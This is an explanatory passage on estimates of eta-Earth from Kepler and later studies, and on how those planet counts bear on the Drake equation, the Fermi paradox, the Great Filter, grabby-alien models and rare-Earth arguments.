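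Eta-Earth equals f_p × n_e only if a "suitable" planet means an Earth-sized one in the habitable zone, and if the equation counts only Sun-like stars. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, note that a planet of the right size in the habitable zone may still be uninhabitable, and that a habitable planet might lie outside the zone. They also note that a 2008 report for NASA and the US National Science Foundation defined eta-Earth as the fraction of stars with at least one such planet. That fraction is lower than f_p × n_e if some stars have two such planets, which is possible because the habitable zone of a Sun-like star is wide enough to hold more than one.

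### Estimates of eta-Earth

In an early Kepler estimate published in 2013, Erik Petigura and colleagues found that about 22 per cent of Sun-like stars have a planet of one to two Earth radii in the habitable zone. They used a wide zone, from 0.5 to 2 AU for a star like the Sun. In 2017 a NASA study group brought together much of the field and agreed on a value of about 0.6 planets per star.

The Kepler team's final estimate, published in 2021, covered two versions of the habitable zone. In the conservative zone, about 1.0 to 1.7 AU for the Sun, water could stay liquid under a wide range of atmospheres. The optimistic zone, about 0.75 to 1.8 AU, adds distances where water could stay liquid only under just the right atmosphere. Its limits assume that Venus and Mars had liquid water early in their history.

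Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity*, examined an error that most earlier estimates had ignored. Many stars that Kepler recorded as single have a companion star too close for the telescope to separate. The companion's light makes a transit look shallower, so Kepler missed more small planets than its team assumed. Bergsten and colleagues took sharper images of 198 Kepler stars with the 5-metre telescope at Palomar Observatory and found such companions around 20 per cent of them. They used this figure as a lower limit on the share of stars with companions, and the 45 per cent typical of nearby Sun-like stars as an upper limit.

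For each limit, they tried placing the planets around the brightest star, the second-brightest star, and either one with equal probability. The last option raised eta-Earth by a factor of 1.18 to 1.46. They report planets per star as percentages, which the table converts to decimals.

| Estimate | Planet radius (Earth = 1) | Habitable zone | Eta-Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petigura, 2013 | 1–2 | 0.5–2 AU | 0.22 (fraction of stars) |
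| NASA study group, 2017 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.75–1.8 AU | about 0.6 |
| Kepler team, 2021 | 0.5–1.5 | conservative | 0.37–0.60 |
| Kepler team, 2021 | 0.5–1.5 | optimistic | 0.58–0.88 |
| Bergsten and colleagues, no companions | 0.7–1.5 | conservative | 0.084 |
| Bergsten and colleagues, planets around either star | 0.7–1.5 | conservative | 0.099–0.123 |
| Bergsten and colleagues, planets around either star | 0.7–1.5 | optimistic | 0.157–0.194 |
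| Nesvorný and colleagues, Poisson models | 0.5–2 | 0.95–1.4 AU | 0.15–0.18 |

Bergsten's group obtained its highest value, 0.251, by assuming that 45 per cent of stars have companions and that all the planets in those systems orbit the second-brightest star. The group did not correct the sizes of the planets Kepler detected. Some of these are larger than they appear, and removing them from the Earth-sized count would lower the result again.

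### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. In one 2020 analysis, lowering the smallest planet radius from 0.75 to 0.5 Earth radii more than doubled eta-Earth. But a 2018 study found a value of 0.36, and Nesvorný's team got 0.12 when they applied the same definition to their own model. In that comparison, the assumed planet population made a much larger difference than the definition.

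Better data have removed other differences. The European satellite Gaia measured the distances to Kepler's stars, which reduced the typical uncertainty in their radii from 27 per cent to 4 per cent. With the improved radii, one estimate of eta-Earth fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Correcting for reliability had a larger effect in the same analysis; without that correction, the estimate would have been 0.30. Bryson and colleagues find that studies since 2020 still disagree despite using similar catalogues and corrections.

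Kepler also detected very few Earth-size planets in or near the habitable zone. The Kepler team's 2021 analysis included only nine candidates of 0.5 to 1.5 Earth radii there, and several of them may be false alarms. In a test that left out the reliability correction, removing one candidate at the edge of the data halved eta-Earth, and removing two cut it to a third. The two ends of the 2021 range, 0.37 and 0.60, come from different assumptions about how many planets Kepler missed at orbital periods beyond 500 days. Each value also has a wide error range, from 0.24 to 1.50 for the higher one.

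Kepler could not observe part of the habitable zone. The outer edge of the Sun's conservative habitable zone, at 1.7 AU, corresponds to an orbital period of about 810 days, beyond the 710-day limit. For hotter stars, even more of the zone lies beyond that limit.

Astronomers therefore have to extrapolate from planets that are larger or closer to their stars. Bergsten's model, for example, uses planets with periods of 2 to 100 days to estimate how many have periods of 363 to 811 days. This kind of extrapolation can badly overestimate the number of Earth-sized planets, because many small planets on close orbits probably started out larger, with thick layers of gas that the star's radiation stripped away. Farther out, such planets would have kept their gas and stayed larger than Earth. A 2019 study found that leaving out the small planets closest to their stars reduced its estimate of eta-Earth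 by a factor of four to eight. Bergsten's model allows for this change with distance, which helps explain why its values are so much lower than the Kepler team's. When He and Ford added the loss of gas to their model, they also found two to four times fewer planets like Venus and Earth.

The planet population may also change beyond the distances that Kepler measured well. Some evidence suggests that the closely spaced systems common in Kepler's data end at orbital periods of around 100 to 300 days. When Nesvorný and colleagues assumed that no planets had periods longer than 300 days, their main estimate fell from 0.17 to 0.05. This assumption is extreme, but Kepler's data are too sparse at these distances to show how far it is from the truth.

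The loss of gas is a good physical reason to prefer values of 0.1 to 0.2 over the 2017 value of 0.6, but it does not make the lower values precise. According to Bryson and colleagues, the size of the extrapolation errors is unknown, and published error ranges usually do not include them.

### PLATO and Earth 2.0

More detections would help most. As of November 2025, the European Space Agency planned to launch its PLATO mission in late 2026. PLATO will look for transits using many small telescopes that share a wide field of view. One prediction is that it will find about a dozen small planets in the habitable zones of Sun-like stars, more than the nine uncertain candidates used in the 2021 estimate.

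Under its basic plan, PLATO would observe two fields for two years each and accept two transits as a detection. Its longest detectable period would be 730 days, barely beyond Kepler's limit, and two faint dips are harder to tell from noise than three. The mission team has also considered observing one field for three years, and the spacecraft's design allows for more than eight years of operation. Part of PLATO's planned field overlaps with Kepler's. If PLATO observed another transit of one of Kepler's doubtful candidates, that detection would become much more reliable, and combining the two data sets could reveal planets with longer periods.

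The Chinese telescope Earth 2.0, planned for launch in 2028, should observe all of Kepler's field for four years. Its team expects to find 10 to 20 small planets in the habitable zones of Sun-like stars and to observe three transits of each. Combined with Kepler's data, its observations could cover the entire habitable zone for most Sun-like stars, so astronomers would no longer need to extrapolate to longer periods.

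## What the counts change in arguments about alien civilizations

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the Galaxy holds many civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, and most published estimates of the time needed to settle the whole Galaxy are around ten million years, so a single early civilization that kept spreading could have reached the solar system long ago. Planet surveys affect only the expectation, and they have changed it less than the discovery of thousands of planets might suggest.

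### The Drake equation with old and new values

Take one star formed per year, two suitable planets per planetary system, life and intelligence on all of them, a one in ten chance of a communicating civilization, and a lifetime of 10,000 years. Then:

N = 1 × f_p × 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 2,000 × f_p

The Green Bank range for f_p, 0.2 to 0.5, gives 400 to 1,000 civilizations. The modern range, from about 0.3 to nearly 1, gives 600 to 2,000. Going from the lowest old value to the highest possible new one multiplies N by only five. Varying the lifetime of civilizations over its 1961 range, with f_p at 0.5, takes N from 100 to 10 million.

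Holding n_e at 2 is also generous. With f_p near 1, it implies about two suitable planets per star, whereas the better-supported Kepler estimates of eta-Earth are between 0.1 and 0.2. Replacing f_p × n_e with those estimates gives only 100 to 200 civilizations. If "suitable" means Earth-sized and in the habitable zone, the surveys have lowered N, even though f_p has probably gone up. The comparison is loose because the Green Bank group may have counted a wider range of worlds as suitable.

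### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson treated the silence as evidence about how hard it is for civilizations to arise and spread. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that expands through space: the right star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and the expansion itself. Apparently none of the roughly 10^21 stars in the part of the universe that could have affected us has produced such a civilization. The probabilities of all the steps, multiplied together, must therefore be about 10^−21 or less, so at least one step must be very improbable.

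Having planets is part of the first step. If Jeans's tidal theory had been right, only about one star in 50 million would have planets, which alone would account for nearly eight of the 21 powers of ten. An f_p of 0.3 or more accounts for half a power at most, leaving the rest to the other steps. Most of this change in the estimate came before the surveys, when astronomers returned to the nebular hypothesis.

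Hanson's illustration has eleven steps, each with an average chance of one in a hundred. Nine are biological, and the other two are a suitable planet and humanity's survival of its present stage. For a biological step, those odds correspond to an expected wait of about thirty billion years. If 10 to 20 per cent of stars have a suitable planet instead of Hanson's 1 per cent, the combined chance of the other ten steps must be 10 to 20 times lower for the overall chance to stay the same. Spread evenly, that makes each step about 1.3 times less likely.

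The missing improbability could lie in the steps before humanity's present stage or in those after it. Hanson concluded that the easier the past steps were, the worse humanity's prospects are, which would make plentiful planets slightly bad news. But the extra improbability need not be divided evenly between past and future steps. Someone unsure whether life begins on one planet in ten or one in 10^30 can assign a factor of 20 to that step and barely change their view of the future.

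The inference also assumes that travel between stars is feasible, that at least some civilizations would keep expanding, and that we would recognize the results. In support, Hanson pointed out that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could, and that a few willing colonists are enough to start an expansion. Hanson also considered that interstellar travel may be far harder than it looks, or that advanced life may leave stars looking natural. In either case, a smaller filter would be enough to explain the silence, and finding more planets would not necessarily mean that any other step is less likely.

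### Best guesses and whole distributions

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that people expect other civilizations largely because they multiply best guesses. Their toy example has nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a one in a billion chance of a civilization per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an expected 100 civilizations, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 × 10^−44.

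Drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time. The average number of civilizations is still 100 because a minority of draws produce many, but the median is only about nine. A few low factors in the same draw are enough to leave the galaxy empty, a possibility that the single best guess does not show.

For the real equation, they assigned each factor a distribution. Most are log-uniform, meaning that the value is equally likely to fall in any tenfold interval within the range. The last column below gives each factor's share of the variance of log N when f_l is left out.

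| Factor | Range | Share of variance without f_l |
|---|---|---|
| R* | 1 to 100 per year | 5% |
| f_p | 0.1 to 1 | 1% |
| n_e | 0.1 to 1 | 1% |
| f_i | 0.001 to 1 | 11% |
| f_c | 0.01 to 1 | 5% |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years | 77% |

Sandberg and colleagues treated the origin of life differently. They modelled the expected number of times life starts on a habitable planet, with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They chose this width because nobody knows how much suitable material a young planet has or how often chemistry in it produces life. In about half of the distribution, life is nearly certain to start on such a planet, and in most of the other half it is extraordinarily rare.

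*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) gives an independent argument for expecting extremes, based on a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. He imagined testing whether an unknown chemical dissolves in water, using many beakers. It would be remarkable if the chemical dissolved in about half of them. The same reasoning suggests that life should start on nearly all suitable planets or on hardly any.

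With these distributions, the mean of N is 27 million but the median is 0.32. The probability that N is below 1 is 52 per cent, and Sandberg and colleagues treat this as the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy. Once f_l is included, f_p accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the variance. Fixing f_p at 1 would lower the probability that N is below 1 only from 52 per cent to about 50.

Accounting for the lack of detected alien civilizations raises the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy to between 53 and 99.6 per cent. The low figure assumes only that a search of 1,000 stars found nothing, and the high one assumes that civilizations would settle the Galaxy. This mainly lowers the estimate of f_l, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. Its median drops by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median L, the time a civilization remains detectable, drops by a factor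 of about two at most. On this analysis, the lack of detections is only weak evidence that civilizations are short-lived.

The most questionable input is the width of the distribution for f_l, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Sandberg and colleagues tested other choices. Making life's origin ten billion times easier had little effect, and setting every factor except f_l to the most optimistic published value still left a 41 per cent chance that N is below 1. When they drew each factor at random from earlier published estimates, the chance was 30 per cent. The chance that we are alone therefore remains substantial, but the exact figure depends on the assumptions.

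*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) uses our existence to set a statistical lower limit on the Drake equation, which would count against the very low values. The usual view is that our existence tells us nothing about how easily life begins, because observers can only find themselves where it did begin. In Sandberg's model, 38 per cent of the probability lies at values so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. Excluding all of them would cut the chance of being alone in the Galaxy from 52 to about 23 per cent.

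Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) conclude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that our existence favours only a chance of observers per suitable site high enough that at least one observer would probably arise somewhere. This gives a weaker lower limit on that chance, roughly one divided by the number of sites. More planets lower this limit, and it excludes very little if the universe extends far beyond the part we can see.

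### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and last until others displace them. No civilization like ours can arise inside such a region. Outside those regions, the chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given volume of space by time t after the Big Bang is:

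(t / k)^n

The model has three parameters: the power n, the timescale k and the expansion speed.

The power comes from the "hard steps" model of evolution, in which life must pass several steps that each normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within time T grows as T^n. Hanson (1998) illustrates the timing with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when the burglar succeeds, the last two locks each take 0.24 hours on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. Hard steps should therefore be spaced about evenly through a planet's history, and their spacing indicates how many there were.

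On Earth, life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, out of a total window of 5.4 billion years. The first interval suggests about 12 hard steps, and the second about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value for the number of hard steps and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

They fit k to our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, by assuming that it is a typical time for a grabby civilization to begin. They infer the expansion speed from the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, we should see huge regions under their control. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers have time to see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly with what we see. With all three parameters set, the model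 implies that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The total number of planets does not affect these predictions, because the model calculates k from the date we appeared, not from planet counts. If surveys showed five times as many suitable sites at every date, k would stay the same and the chance per site would have to be one-fifth as large, so the forecast of when we meet aliens would not change. If the chance per site were held fixed instead, (t/k)^n would be five times larger, which with n = 6 amounts to reducing k by about a quarter.

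The kind of star does affect how early we seem to be. About 95 per cent of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about 2,000. Under the power law with n = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life, provided the chance remains small. If M-dwarf planets stay habitable for trillions of years, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future, and humanity would be in the earliest 1 per cent. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival, because civilizations like ours must appear before grabby aliens fill the universe.

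One objection is that M-dwarf planets may not be habitable, since many keep one side permanently facing the star and flares may strip away their air. Hanson and colleagues reply that favouring heavier stars is not enough to remove the puzzle, and that small stars must be excluded almost entirely. They add that such problems matter less on ocean worlds. Yet if planets stay habitable for at most ten billion years, Hanson and colleagues' calculations with n = 6 put us at up to the 10.6th percentile, which is early but hardly astonishing. Brewer and colleagues conclude from our orbiting a G-type star that life around M dwarfs may be uncommon, though it could continue far into the future. Surveys have shown that M dwarfs have plenty of planets, but they have not shown how long those planets stay habitable.

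Other critics question the hard steps themselves. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that beings like humans were a more predictable outcome than the model implies, based on the joint history of life and the Earth's surface. The paper offers this as a testable alternative and does not claim to refute the hard-steps model. If it is right, the power law and the claim that we are very early both lose their main support.

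Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, considers the grabby model weakened by this dispute and offers a simpler one without hard steps. Its only parameters are the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading technology, the speed at which it spreads and the date launches begin. Technology spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, with launches beginning 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, would fill half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million had launched it. This threshold, equivalent to one star in 10^17, does not depend on how many planets each star has. Kipping also cautions that our existence in an empty region is weak evidence that most of the universe is empty, since observers would arise only in regions the technology had not reached.

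The assumption that expansion is easy to see is also disputed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the grabby model limits the density of expanding civilizations in space more than their visibility. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes these civilizations make may be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, the rest of the model still applies, but we can no longer infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky.

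### The rare-Earth position

Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued in *Rare Earth* (2000) that complex life needs many conditions that few planets meet. Planet counts do not refute this, because surveys measure size, mass and orbit, not air, water or life. Mars has about half the Earth's radius and orbits at 1.5 AU, so it would count towards the Kepler team's 2021 estimate of eta-Earth even in the conservative habitable zone. In *Modelling the Milky Way's exoplanet population based on cosmological galaxy simulations*, Padois, del Ser and colleagues (2025) class 52.5 per cent of the planets in their simulated solar neighbourhood as "Earth-like", which means only that they have less than 2 Earth masses and less than 1.25 Earth radii.

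Sandberg and colleagues note that n_e could be as low as 10^−12 under rare-Earth arguments. They use a range of 0.1 to 1 themselves, counting planets that need to be little more than rocky and in the habitable zone. Part of the disagreement is about whether a condition such as a stable climate belongs in n_e or f_l, but the condition is equally hard to meet in either term.

In 2024 Manuel Scherf, Helmut Lammer and Laurenz Sproß tried to quantify some of these conditions in *Eta-Earth Revisited II*. They defined an Earth-like habitat as a rocky planet that can keep an atmosphere of mostly nitrogen and oxygen, with little carbon dioxide, at a distance from its star that suits complex life. They estimated how many stars in the Galaxy's disc would let such an atmosphere survive, then accounted for how common rocky planets are, whether they have both oceans and dry land, and the possible need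 for a large moon. With up to 10 per cent carbon dioxide in the air, they found a maximum of about 250,000 habitats, with an error range from 10,000 to more than 7 million. With a limit of 1 per cent, the maximum was about 60,000.

These are maximums because the calculation leaves out requirements that nobody can yet quantify, including the origin of life. They also apply only to life that needs air like the Earth's, and advanced life might take other paths, for example on ocean worlds. But if Earth-like air is necessary, that requirement lowers N far more than any change in f_p would. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 250,000 habitats amount to 2.5 per million stars. Using that figure for f_p × n_e in the earlier example lowers N from between 100 and 200 to 0.0025.
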